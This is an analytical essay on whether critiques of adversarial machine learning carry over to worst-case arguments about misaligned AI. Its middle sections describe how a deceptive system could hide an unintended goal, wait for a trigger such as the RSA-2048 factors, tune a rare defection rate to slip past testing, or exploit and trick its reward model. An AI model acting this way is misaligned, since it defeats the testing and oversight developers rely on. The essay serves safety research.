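Security engineers have long assumed a knowledgeable attacker because secrets can leak. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and engineers still warn against relying on an attacker's ignorance, which they call "security by obscurity". A secret can get out all at once, often through a mistake that has nothing to do with machine learning. Clearview AI, a face recognition company that serves police forces, exposed its source code and passwords through a badly configured server. The email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers collected enough of these scores to train a copy of the model, then used the copy to design emails that got past the original.

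Attackers' ignorance of a system does help protect it, but only as long as they remain ignorant. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those who knew everything. That might be enough protection where attackers can't easily try again, but it won't stop a spammer who can send a million emails and is satisfied if a third of them arrive.

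Attacks also come to require less knowledge and effort over time. Eykholt and colleagues ran attacks from a free software library, so people who use those attacks no longer have to work out the mathematics. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies fix the weaknesses that are easier to exploit, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option for attackers. This is plausible, though they offer no data on how soon it might happen.

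Still, the reply supports only part of the usual attack model. Kerckhoffs's principle is about what attackers know, and it doesn't imply that they can make unlimited attempts unnoticed. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and knew the models' parameters, yet their attacks seldom worked on the first try. They recommend that systems stop answering after several bad inputs, much as a website locks an account after too many wrong passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues don't object to perfect-knowledge attackers in research, but they argue that such attackers are a poor guide to what a company should fix first.

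### What the record of real attacks shows

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found real cases of both evasion and poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. But public records of such attacks are thin. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports, and a search for "evasion" returned two results and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

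Most of the well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. Among the eight that Raff and colleagues examined in 2025, the only clear crime was a tax fraud in China that brought in $77 million. The fraudsters took high-definition photographs of other people, animated them with a deepfake app, and used a modified phone to feed the results straight into a face recognition system. They controlled the input completely, didn't need to keep it close to any original, and, as far as anyone knows, didn't compute a gradient.

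So the record up to 2025 largely supports the slogan, with two reservations. First, victims may not notice a successful attack or may keep quiet about it, and there is no reliable way to tell from an altered input how somebody made it. Second, Eykholt and colleagues regard jailbreaks, prompts that get a large language model to ignore its safety training, as the new form of evasion. Anyone can type a prompt into a public chatbot, so an attacker needs much less access than the older research assumed.

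### Two opposite meanings of "unrealistic"

Gilmer and colleagues said in 2018 that the standard attacker had too few options, while the later critics say that the attacker knows too much and tries too hard. Let A now be the set of inputs that the standard rules allow and B the larger set that a real attacker could submit. Write L(x) for the model's loss on an input x, and x̂ for the worst input that an attacker with limited knowledge and patience manages to find in A. Then

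$$L(\hat{x})\;\le\;\max_{x\in A}L(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in B}L(x)$$

The standard attack model tries to measure the middle term. The first charge is that this number is too low because real attackers can choose from all of B, and the second is that it's too high because they won't find the maximum.

Evtimov and colleagues make both charges in one sentence, saying that most real attackers can't make small changes to a model's inputs and that nobody can restrict attackers to such changes. Both can be true, since a real attacker often searches clumsily but has a great many options. The formula doesn't determine whether such an attacker does more or less damage than the standard one, though in the random-line attack on handwritten digits, the clumsy attacker did more.

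Calling the attackers in adversarial machine learning unrealistic could mean that the research exaggerated the danger or that it understated it. Only the later charge, that attack models assume too much knowledge and effort, could support the view that worst-case reasoning exaggerates the danger. That charge rests on facts about human criminals, such as what they know, what their time is worth and whether an easier crime is available. It would apply to a misaligned system only if the system knew as little about its evaluator or were as unwilling to make the effort.

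## What worst-case arguments about misaligned AI assume

An attacker's ignorance and impatience are relevant only to arguments that involve an attacker. Some worst-case arguments about misaligned AI have no attacker, and in others the attacker is the AI system itself. Few people who make these arguments list their premises, so any list is partly a reconstruction.

| Argument | What does the searching | Over what set | What chooses the inputs | What has to be true |
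|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search argument | Training, or the system's own planning | Possible policies, outputs or plans | The search, which decides what the evaluator has to judge | The evaluator overrates something very harmful, and the search finds it before anyone corrects the error |
| Rare-failure argument | Nothing | Every situation the system could meet | Users and events | Catastrophic failures exist, deployment reaches one, and one is enough |
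| Strategic argument | The misaligned system | Times and ways to act against its developers | Users and events, but the system decides which ones to act on | The system has a harmful goal, hides it during testing, and can do lasting harm |

### The security mindset

The general attitude behind these arguments owes a lot to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a computer security professional asks a philanthropist to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 inputs. The professional supposes that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find any of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might.

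The philanthropist takes this to mean that the programmer is trying to outwit a clever enemy. The professional replies that this is almost right, but "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that selects strongly for unusual outcomes can push a program into states its designer never imagined, even if the process has no mind.

Yudkowsky calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time "ordinary paranoia." Someone with a security mindset tries to depend on fewer assumptions. An ordinary paranoid hides the password file, while someone with a security mindset has the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that can confirm the password but is very hard to reverse. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI that might improve itself overnight. Its developers should build it to stop after a certain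 amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it, so that they don't have to guess how fast it could improve.

This is good advice for designers, but it isn't a reason to expect disaster. In a sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the professional warns that ordinary paranoia won't be enough for a new and complicated system that has to withstand "adverse optimization". Anyone making a worst-case argument still has to establish whether a given AI system will face any.

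Some worst-case assumptions are meant to make a method robust, not to predict what will happen. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares them to cryptographers' assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. Cryptographers know that usually nobody is listening, but a method that works under this assumption also works in easier cases. Alignment researchers sometimes assume for the same reason that they will have no tools for looking inside a model. Criticizing these assumptions as unlikely would be a mistake, although one could still ask whether they make the problem needlessly hard. The three arguments in the table, by contrast, claim that something may actually go wrong.

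### Strong search and a flawed evaluator

Suppose developers train a system to produce plans that a reward model rates highly. Under the search argument, this leads to disaster only if four things are true. The reward model has to overrate some bad plans. The search has to reach those plans and select them over good ones. The harm has to be severe, since a reward model that overrates long-winded answers is only a nuisance. And the developers have to miss the problem until it is too late to fix.

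None of this requires a system that wants to harm anyone, because the search may just be stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.

There is decent evidence for the premise that evaluators have errors to find. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, points out that large language models and superhuman game-playing systems like AlphaZero are both highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. If an evaluator is a neural network, it is probably vulnerable too. This is much weaker evidence about whether the errors are severe.

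People can correct a reward model as training goes on, which might break the argument at its last step. FAR.AI replies that the main system may exploit the reward model faster than a person can correct it, or may learn to trick the person. According to the essay, imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy examples of good behavior, is less of a concern. The optimization only pushes the system to match the examples, and the closest it comes to exploiting an evaluator is copying them too closely, which is fairly harmless. The search argument is therefore weaker for imitation learning than for training against a reward model.

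It also matters whether the search is for harm or only for a high score. Shlegeris points out that if half the policies that training might find are aligned, developers have about a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, because gradient descent isn't working against them. He contrasts this with ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably come up with something they miss, and if they block some of its options, it can use another. Training against a flawed reward model falls between these cases, because it favors errors that raise the score but doesn't specifically favor the most harmful ones.

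### One failure in 100 million

The rare-failure argument assumes that a system works nearly all the time and is used a very large number of times, but not that anything is searching for its failures.

Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in every 100 million uses, and its developers run a million tests that resemble real use. The chance that they see even one failure is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-8}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1\%$$

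The developers will almost certainly conclude that the system is fine. If people then use it a billion times, it will fail about ten times, and the chance that it never fails is about one in 22,000. The developers would have needed about 300 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100 million. Even a rate just below that would mean nearly ten failures in a billion uses.

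The arithmetic starts from a failure rate that nobody knows. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) starts from the test results instead. Let n be the number of tests, all of them passed, and m the number of uses after deployment. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. Then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure in deployment})=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

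With a million tests and a billion uses, this is 99.9%. Passing every test is reassuring only if developers run far more tests than there will be uses, which, as Hubinger says, is hard.

But the 99.9% comes mostly from the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails. Someone who starts with even odds between a system that never fails and one that fails once in 100 million uses should still put the chance of the flawed system at just under 50% after a million passed tests. Reasons for or against expecting rare catastrophic failures therefore have to come from something other than these tests, such as how developers train these systems or what has happened with similar ones.

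One such reason is that developers usually train for good average performance. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this may do little to control rare, very harmful events, and that there may be too many possible inputs for anyone to find the ones that cause such events by searching.

The example also assumes that tests resemble real use. If the world changes after deployment, the tests give an even weaker guarantee. But the example assumes that a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. Hubinger works through scenarios in which a catastrophe takes several failures, and in those cases the same test results give a much better guarantee.

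### When average performance is enough

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call a setting low-stakes if no single action is catastrophic, so the goal is good average performance. For example, ten failures in a billion uses would be very good for a spam filter. In a high-stakes setting, catastrophic outcomes are possible and developers have to avoid the worst failures.

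Ziegler credits the distinction to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, a setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, add those mistakes to the training data and train it again. Christiano's formal goal is for the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, to grow no faster than

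$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. Making a hundred times as many decisions raises this limit only tenfold, so the average loss per decision keeps shrinking. But if a single decision can lose everything at stake, ρ is so large that the limit is useless. The limit is proven only for convex loss functions, which have a single valley. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano thinks something similar holds for them in practice.

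The split affects the three arguments differently. Without high stakes, the rare-failure argument no longer holds, because people can tolerate rare failures. The strategic argument is also much weaker, since a system that can't do lasting damage before its next round of training has little to gain by waiting for the right moment.

The search argument can still hold, however. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin that world if people couldn't understand the steps but kept approving them. Retraining wouldn't help, because the error would be in the evaluator's judgment.

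In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler says that a really intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions if it wanted to. Whether this is true depends partly on how much developers let a system do before someone checks.

### A system that waits for its moment

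In the strategic argument, catastrophic failures are deliberate. A system has picked up a goal its developers didn't intend, and it understands that they would change that goal if they knew about it. It therefore behaves well until it has a chance to do something they can't reverse.

A system like this has to tell real use from testing. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes. In 2019 nobody had published the primes. Finding them is extremely hard, but checking them takes a single multiplication. A system could behave perfectly until it sees the two primes in its input. No tester could produce that input without factoring the number, yet someone may well publish the primes during the system's lifetime. A simpler system could check the date instead.

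What if the system can't tell the difference at all? It could still act at random, very rarely, and hope that the moment comes after deployment. Hubinger models a system that gains something only by acting against its developers during deployment, which requires it to get through testing first. If it acts with probability r at each step, it will choose r to maximize

$$(1-r)^{n}\left[1-(1-r)^{m}\right]$$

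The first factor is the chance of getting through n tests without acting, and the second is the chance of acting at least once in m real uses. With a million tests and a billion uses, the best choice of r is about one in 145 million. The tests would then expose the system about 0.7% of the time, and its plan would succeed about 99% of the time.

That is close to the failure rate in the earlier example, but here the system has chosen the rate to suit the number of tests. If it expected more testing, it would act more rarely. This is hard to do, because the system has to know roughly how many tests there will be and control its behavior to within a few parts in a billion. The model also assumes that acting once is enough to succeed.

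Filan suggests that the system could also steer the world into a situation it has never seen before and misbehave there. Ziegler replies that the steering would already count as unacceptable behavior, and that overseers should catch it then. His reply depends on overseers being able to recognize the steering.

The strategic argument depends on the AI having an unintended goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that, without substantial effort to prevent it, AI systems with broadly human-level abilities could learn goals that people would find very undesirable. They think this could happen with training methods similar to those already in use, and that the systems could learn to act deceptively because deception earns more reward. They make a case for taking this possibility seriously, and a reader who finds it unconvincing has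 little reason to accept the strategic argument.

### Malign failures and how to prevent them

Christiano distinguishes benign failures, in which a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign ones, in which it still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. A benign failure can do serious damage or help an outside attacker, but it doesn't systematically work against human values. Christiano thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to rule out every benign failure, but he is more hopeful about ruling out malign ones.

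The line between them isn't always clear. Suppose a system predicts what people want, then searches through every strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, an ordinary error has directed a powerful search at the wrong goal. The search argument then applies to a system that nobody would have called malign beforehand.

Hubinger uses a related idea from Christiano called acceptability. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting, but deceiving the developers might not be. The hope is that developers could be satisfied with a system that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and that requiring it to always behave acceptably wouldn't make training much harder. This requirement is much weaker than requiring a correct or stable answer to every input, because a system can change its answer without doing anything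 unacceptable.

Christiano discusses three ways to get this kind of worst-case performance. One is adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for inputs that cause a catastrophic failure. The adversary may well miss some. As an illustration, Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a thousand years only 34. The world is much more complicated than any training process, so it will produce failures that the search never reached. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that developers would have to find every way the system could fail, because a single one they missed could cause a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough information might find them all, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had.

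An adversary also can't construct some of the inputs that matter, as the RSA-2048 example shows. Christiano proposes letting it describe them instead. It could describe "an input that contains the two primes", and an overseer would judge what the system would do if it received one. Hubinger calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs. They need limits, because an adversary that could describe "an input that would make this system want to kill everyone" would succeed against any system.

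Hubinger prefers to weigh each description by how likely it is to come true:

$$\Pr(\text{unacceptable behavior})\approx\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr(\alpha)\times\Pr(\text{unacceptable behavior}\mid\alpha)$$

where α is a description of an input. If there is a 20% chance that the system will see the primes and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, the risk is 18%. Far-fetched descriptions get little weight. The difficulty is that someone has to estimate both numbers, and the second one concerns inputs that nobody can produce and try out.

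Ziegler and his colleagues tested plain adversarial training on a small stand-in for catastrophe. A language model added a sentence to a piece of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced a new injury. Contractors, who could see the classifier's score, wrote passages to fool it, and the researchers retrained it on the passages that worked. They had hoped for extremely high reliability, and Ziegler told Filan the results were a little disappointing. The classifier got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but probably not many others, and its reliability on ordinary text didn't measurably improve.

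Christiano's next option is verification, a proof that no input leads to catastrophic behavior. Such proofs are very hard for complicated systems, and someone must specify what counts as catastrophic. He suggests that a slow but trustworthy model of a human overseer could serve as the specification. Shah replied that most verification methods depend on consulting the specification quickly and without limit, and this one would be slow to consult. He also expected a worst-case guarantee to take far more consultations than ordinary training. Christiano answered that it might not take more if the property was easy to satisfy and the system's main task was hard, and Shah agreed that the consultations wouldn't always be an obstacle.

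The remaining option is transparency, which means looking inside the system to see how it reaches its decisions. Christiano imagines aliens who train humans to solve mathematics problems. The aliens' tests might show that the humans always cooperate, but looking inside the humans' heads would show that they cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would escape if they could. He thinks malign failures should be easier to spot this way than benign ones. A malign failure takes intelligence, and the parts of a system that make it intelligent must have done something useful on the training data, so developers can study how those parts work on that data.

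Shah at first took this to mean that systems couldn't act intelligently outside familiar situations, but he accepted Christiano's explanation that it didn't. He also objected that nobody can guarantee the tools will reveal every kind of failure in a form people understand, and that objection still seems right. Christiano similarly worries that if developers keep training away the failures they can see, only hidden ones may remain.

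There may also be no policy that avoids catastrophe whatever happens. One commenter on *Learning with catastrophes* called the assumption that such a policy exists "somewhat strong". The same commenter suspected that a system that willingly accepts correction would have learned enough to avoid catastrophes in practice, even without special training for the worst case.

### Why small perturbations don't appear in the premises

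None of the three arguments involves a given input that can be changed only slightly. A search for high-scoring plans can end far from any plan the developers had in mind. A rare failure can happen in a completely new situation or in an ordinary one. A system that waits for two prime numbers can respond to them regardless of how close the rest of the input is to anything in its training data. Ziegler contrasts the usual academic threat model of "some small imperceptible perturbation" with a catastrophe that could happen on any input.

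People cite small-perturbation attacks as evidence for these arguments, but the attacks support some premises better than others. They show that a network can do well on ordinary tests and still make errors that a search will find. But an image classifier that mislabels a dog as a frog has made a benign error, which doesn't show that a system would pursue a harmful goal or that a reward model would give its highest score to a disaster.

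Those premises need the most support. The strategic argument fails if training doesn't produce harmful goals, however many adversarial examples researchers find. The search argument works without such goals only if the evaluator's errors are severe. The rare-failure argument needs some reason to think that the untested failures include catastrophic ones, and either a harmful goal or a severe evaluator error would provide it. An ordinary malfunction in a system that controls something dangerous enough would also provide it, but that is a familiar engineering problem unrelated to misalignment.

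## Which parts of the critique carry over to misaligned AI

Pointing out that real attackers aren't limited to small changes doesn't refute any of the three arguments. The critique might still matter indirectly, as a lesson about how a research field can go wrong. The strongest version of that argument is roughly as follows.

For about five years, capable researchers studied the worst case over a convenient set of inputs, and many of them described this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked for people who would carry out such attacks and found none. Later case studies found real attackers using simple tricks. The defenses often made models less accurate on ordinary inputs and didn't protect them against other kinds of attack. People who worry about misaligned AI also start from a worst case that suits their theories, and they assume the AI has whatever knowledge and determination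 that case requires. Their arguments therefore deserve little weight until somebody describes a realistic system with a realistic goal and a realistic way of reaching it.

Under this version of the critique, a disaster may be possible, but the record of a neighboring field is a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever invokes the worst case.

### Who has made this argument

Apparently nobody made it in print between 2018 and 2022, so the version above is a reconstruction.

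The most likely place to find the critique applied to misaligned AI would be the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend. *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018) highlighted the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. The contributor who summarized it, signing as Dan H, called it his favorite paper of the year because it countered talk of "doom" from adversarial examples. But he was criticizing media coverage and research labs' publicity, and he didn't extend the point to misaligned AI. He saw small perturbations as a simplified problem that researchers could work on before moving to a more realistic one.

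A blog post praised the paper by Gilmer and colleagues as one of the most level-headed things the blogger had read on "AI safety/security" in a while. Apart from using that phrase, the post does not connect AI safety with security.

One reader of *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, a 2019 post by the machine learning researcher Catherine Olsson, understood why optimizing for an imperfect measurement is a problem. But the reader couldn't see what small-perturbation examples had to do with it beyond "general handwaving about the deficiencies of machine learning." That is a reasonable doubt about one kind of evidence, but it doesn't undercut the worst-case arguments themselves.

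Other researchers agreed that the standard attacks were unrealistic but drew nearly the opposite lesson. In an interview on AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, Adam Gleave said that people often don't care how well an image classifier performs, because a label has no direct effect on the world. He concluded that robustness might matter much more in systems that take actions. Nicholas Carlini made much the same point to alignment researchers in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example was a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole after a tiny change. He took this as a sign of something fundamental about machine learning models, though he said it was not a real threat.

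People may well have made the transfer argument in conversation, or silently dismissed worries about misaligned AI because of it. But no one has defended the argument publicly, and doing so might have improved it.

### Five claims against three arguments

The transfer argument combines several claims that can be true or relevant separately.

| Claim in the critique | Search argument | Rare-failure argument | Strategic argument |
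|---|---|---|---|
| The small-change limit fits no real attacker | No effect, except on the examples people cite | Same | Same |
| Easier routes exist than fooling the model | Changes what developers should protect | Little effect, since nobody chooses a route | Changes what developers should protect |
| Success on the toy problem does not generalize | Weakens proposed solutions | Weakens proposed solutions | Weakens proposed solutions |
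| Attackers lack knowledge and queries | Mostly fails during training | Does not apply | Applies in part |
| No motivated attacker has been shown | Does not apply, since the search needs no motive | Does not apply | Applies, because the motive is in dispute |

The claim about small changes matters least, because worst-case arguments about misaligned AI don't depend on the system being limited to small changes. The claim does count against lazily concluding from a doctored photograph that advanced AI will end in catastrophe.

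Carlini and colleagues defend research on small changes more carefully. They say that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models, although a model that resists small changes may fail under them too. This is probably right if the real attacker can make the same small changes. It is less clear when the model under attack is an evaluator that reads text or watches a robot, because there may be no equivalent of shifting every pixel by 3%.

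Dan H also suggested a case where the limit might be realistic. Someone who wants to stop face detection software from working on their Facebook photos would still want the photos to look normal to friends. This is a decent example of what Gilmer and colleagues searched for and failed to find, though this attacker is only protecting their own privacy.

#### Easier routes

Gilmer and colleagues propose a test for any security game of this kind. If the attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a labeling error, the game may be missing something important. For instance, an earlier paper suggested that a criminal could alter a check so that a bank's neural network reads a larger amount. But check fraud already works without fooling a network, and a mismatch between the image of the check and the transaction would only help a bank teller reverse the transaction sooner.

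AI systems take easier routes too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of a system exploiting a bug in the simulator that serves as its environment. The flaw is in the simulator, and the evaluator may judge plans perfectly well. So the usual version of the search argument, in which an evaluator overrates a bad plan, may be too narrow.

An attacker who goes around a defense still gets in, but the existence of other routes affects where developers should focus. Gilmer and colleagues recommend looking at defenses outside the classifier. A voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone that unlocks by face can check a depth map and a heat map as well as a picture. AI developers could similarly restrict what a system can do, or add checks that don't all depend on the same evaluator. This may be the critique's most useful lesson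 for alignment researchers.

Developers could also weaken the search, but this might rule out surprising solutions that they want. The 2018 paper on reward modeling contrasts the simulator bug with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favor. A search that is too weak to find the bug may also be too weak to find such a move.

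#### Solutions that don't generalize

If defenses against small changes don't carry over to other attacks, developers should distrust any safety claim based on one kind of test. Ziegler's injury classifier, for example, improved mainly at resisting the kinds of attack it was trained on.

A skeptic could go further and predict that alignment research on small stand-in problems will be wasted in the same way. That may be true, but it would give the skeptic more reason to worry about misaligned AI.

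#### Knowledge and queries

Training usually gives a search plenty of chances to find the evaluator's errors. This weakens the claim about knowledge and queries, which looks more promising for the skeptic because it might show that a search would never find those errors. During training, a reward model scores each output that the system produces. If it scores 500 outputs at each of 10,000 steps, that is five million queries, about 500 times as many as the busiest team needed in the phishing competition. Developers won't block these queries, since the reward model exists to answer them. The system doesn't need to know anything about the reward model either, because the training method strengthens whatever happens to score well.

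Developers can't rely on keeping a reward model's errors secret, because the errors fail both conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a defense's secrets. The defender must be able to replace a leaked secret easily, but replacing these errors means collecting new human ratings and training again. An attacker must also be unable to extract the secret by querying the system, but each score reveals a little about where the errors are. A separate evaluator that developers never use in training would come much closer to meeting the conditions. However, they would have to avoid repeatedly picking whichever system it scores highest, since that selection would be another search that could find its errors.

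The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to go first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the attack depends on the details of the defender's model, there is no fixed set of examples to train on. Training against a reward model is normally this second case, which is harder for the defender. The developers choose the reward model, and the search for high-reward outputs then adapts to that model's errors. If they retrain the reward model on the bad outputs, it may have different errors for the search to find.

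After deployment, a system trying to get a harmful plan past a human reviewer may have only one chance and little information about what the reviewer checks. If it fails, the developers may retrain it or shut it down. So the later critics' doubts about all-knowing attackers have some force against the strategic argument. How much depends largely on the developers, who can limit what a system learns about its tests and how many attempts it gets.

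The rare-failure argument is untouched, since the users who supply the inputs aren't trying to find anything.

#### The demand for an example

Gilmer and colleagues say that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should offer at least one good motivating example. By their standards, a hypothetical AI system could be that example. They want researchers to think ahead about hypothetical threats, though with a bias toward situations that resemble the real world, and they describe their own scenarios as sketches. They expect an honest attempt to say what the attacker wants and can do.

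The search argument can meet this demand without reference to a motive. It needs a plausible reward model, a plausible training run and some kind of harmful output that the reward model would score too highly. The rare-failure argument needs a realistic use of the system and a reason to expect catastrophic errors in that use.

The demand is harder for the strategic argument to meet. Nobody has to explain why a spammer would want to send spam, but people disagree about whether an AI system would have a harmful goal. Critics can fairly ask for evidence that training can produce such goals and that systems will hide them. Experiments and incidents involving real systems can supply that evidence, so the answer may change over time.

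The bias toward real cases makes most sense when mistakes have minor consequences. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed for senders who deliberately misspell telltale words. The filter would still fail in the worst case, but it dealt with a trick that was common at the time. Its designers could wait to see what spammers did, because one missed email does little harm. Waiting for the first example is a much worse policy if that example could do irreversible harm.

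That can't excuse everyone who makes a worst-case argument from giving evidence, because people could say the same about any catastrophe they imagine. As a reasonable middle ground, those making the argument should describe a specific mechanism and show on a small scale that its parts work.

### Searching for the worst case without an attacker

A worst-case search can also be used to measure a system, and that use doesn't require an attacker, realistic or not.

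Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons to study defenses against adversarial examples, and only one concerns security. On security, they acknowledge in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, a common example in the field.

Another reason is that real environments contain randomness that is hard to predict, and random tests can easily miss a one-in-a-billion failure.

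Carlini and colleagues also want to compare machines with people. On many well-studied tasks, machines are about as accurate as people or better, but an adversary can often reduce their accuracy to the level of random guessing, far below what even the most uninformed person would manage. Carlini and colleagues think this suggests a fundamental difference in how people and machines make decisions, so they treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. The contrast isn't perfect, because people who have very little time to look also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

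How much a simulated attacker should know depends on the purpose of the test. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders may reasonably assume that they can't see the model, but someone measuring the worst case for a self-driving car's vision has no reason to withhold any information from the attacker. An engineer can load a bridge far beyond its expected traffic without predicting that such traffic will arrive, and a researcher can likewise test against a fully informed attacker without predicting that one will appear. This answers much of the complaint that attackers in research know too much.

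Olsson's post makes the same distinction between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat model. She thought that machine learning experts usually understood the difference but that people in media and policy often missed it. Shah wasn't sure that researchers agreed with her. He commented that many papers introduce new kinds of adversarial examples without really explaining why, or without presenting them as unsolved research problems. He added that the researchers might think of them that way but believe they have to present their papers differently to get them accepted.

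Shah also saw a parallel within AI safety. Conceptual researchers ask how to solve a problem in principle, under simplifying assumptions they know are false, while engineers try to make an approach work in more complicated environments. If he's right, a safety researcher can repeat the mistake in the defense papers by presenting a simplifying assumption as a forecast.

Gilmer and colleagues don't object to worst-case search as a research tool. They write that errors an adversary finds are still errors, and worth removing if possible. On the purpose of such work, Carlini wrote in his 2021 slides that he didn't care whether a defense was robust, only whether "we learn something new."

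However, measuring the worst case shows developers how bad it is, but not how likely. If only one input in 10^40 causes a disaster and nothing is searching for that input, the disaster will almost certainly never happen. People who argue from the worst case therefore have to say what would bring it about, which could be a search, an enormous number of uses, or the system's own choice. The transfer argument is most persuasive against people who don't.

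### What a failed attack proves

If attacks succeed, the system has errors. Carlini argues in his talk that if an adversary who is trying to make something happen can't do it, it won't happen by chance either, because otherwise the adversary would have succeeded. He and his colleagues write more cautiously in their 2019 paper, claiming only that a powerful adversary's failure is strong evidence against accidental misbehavior.

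Developers can't rule out accidents by hiring good attackers, though it would be very useful if they could. An attacker can always imitate chance by trying random inputs, but can't try as many as the system will encounter in the world.

The system in the rare-failure example would probably survive a million random attempts and then fail several times in a billion uses. For a failed attack to be reassuring, each attempt has to be much more likely than an ordinary use to hit a failure. Let k be how many times more likely it is, n the number of attempts, m the number of uses and r the failure rate in ordinary use. If the attempts are independent and nkr is the expected number of failures that they uncover, then roughly

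$$\Pr(\text{attacker finds nothing})\approx e^{-nkr},\qquad \text{expected failures in use}=mr$$

Suppose developers test a system with a million attempts to make it fail, and it would then fail about once in a billion uses after deployment. To have at most a 5% chance of missing the problem, they need each attempt to be about 3,000 times as likely to cause a failure as an ordinary use (k ≈ 3,000). An attacker who can follow gradients through an image classifier may do far better than that. It is harder to say whether people who write prompts by hand do.

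Even skilled attackers often miss effective attacks at first. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks on thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, each published with its own robustness evaluation. The researchers read each paper for weaknesses and then built attacks to fit them. They didn't conclude that the underlying techniques were worthless, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless somebody designed it for the system in question.

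The attacker also has to search the right inputs. Suppose an attacker searches a set S perfectly and finds nothing. The chance that the system fails on a given use is then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\;\le\;\Pr(x\notin S)$$

This is reassuring only if nearly every input x that the system will receive is in S. In the standard attacks, S consists of small neighborhoods around test images, and almost every new photograph lies outside all of them. The search therefore provides only statistical evidence about new photographs, as any other test would.

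Carlini extends the claim to misaligned AI, which is a much bigger step. He argues that if someone maliciously trying to make a model deceive its user can't manage it, the model won't just happen to discover how. But the attacker tries inputs on a finished model, and whether a model learns to deceive depends on how developers train it, so the result may not apply to the next training run. The attack would also miss a system that deliberately waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048 before it acts, since no attacker can supply them.

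Carlini's claim therefore helps answer the rare-failure argument when the attacker is good and can reach the relevant inputs, but it does little to answer the strategic argument. An attacker's success also doesn't show that the same error would have occurred by chance, because random changes usually affect a model's output less than adversarial ones do.

### A contest without a perturbation budget

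Some researchers accepted that the small-change limit was artificial, dropped it and kept the worst-case standard. In September 2018, two months after the critique appeared, Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a public contest on those terms in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Their co-authors included Goodfellow, Olsson and Christiano, who had thought about worst cases from quite different directions. The group wanted models that never make confident mistakes, which they said would help protect against accidents as well as attacks.

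The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A defender's model had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. It could abstain on the rest and on any image from an attacker. An attacker would get the model and its code and could submit any images, up to ten a day.

Human judges, rather than a perturbation budget, determined which images counted. At least three judges had to agree that an image definitely showed a bird and definitely not a bicycle, or the reverse. The bird or bicycle had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the image. If the model then confidently gave the wrong answer, the defense was broken. Half of the prize money would go to the first defense to survive 90 days, and the rest to successful attackers.

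The contest gave attackers full access even though few real attackers would have it. Brown and colleagues explained that they wanted models that make no confident mistakes, not models whose mistakes are merely hard to find. This is the measurement view again, and it makes surveys of real attackers irrelevant to the contest.

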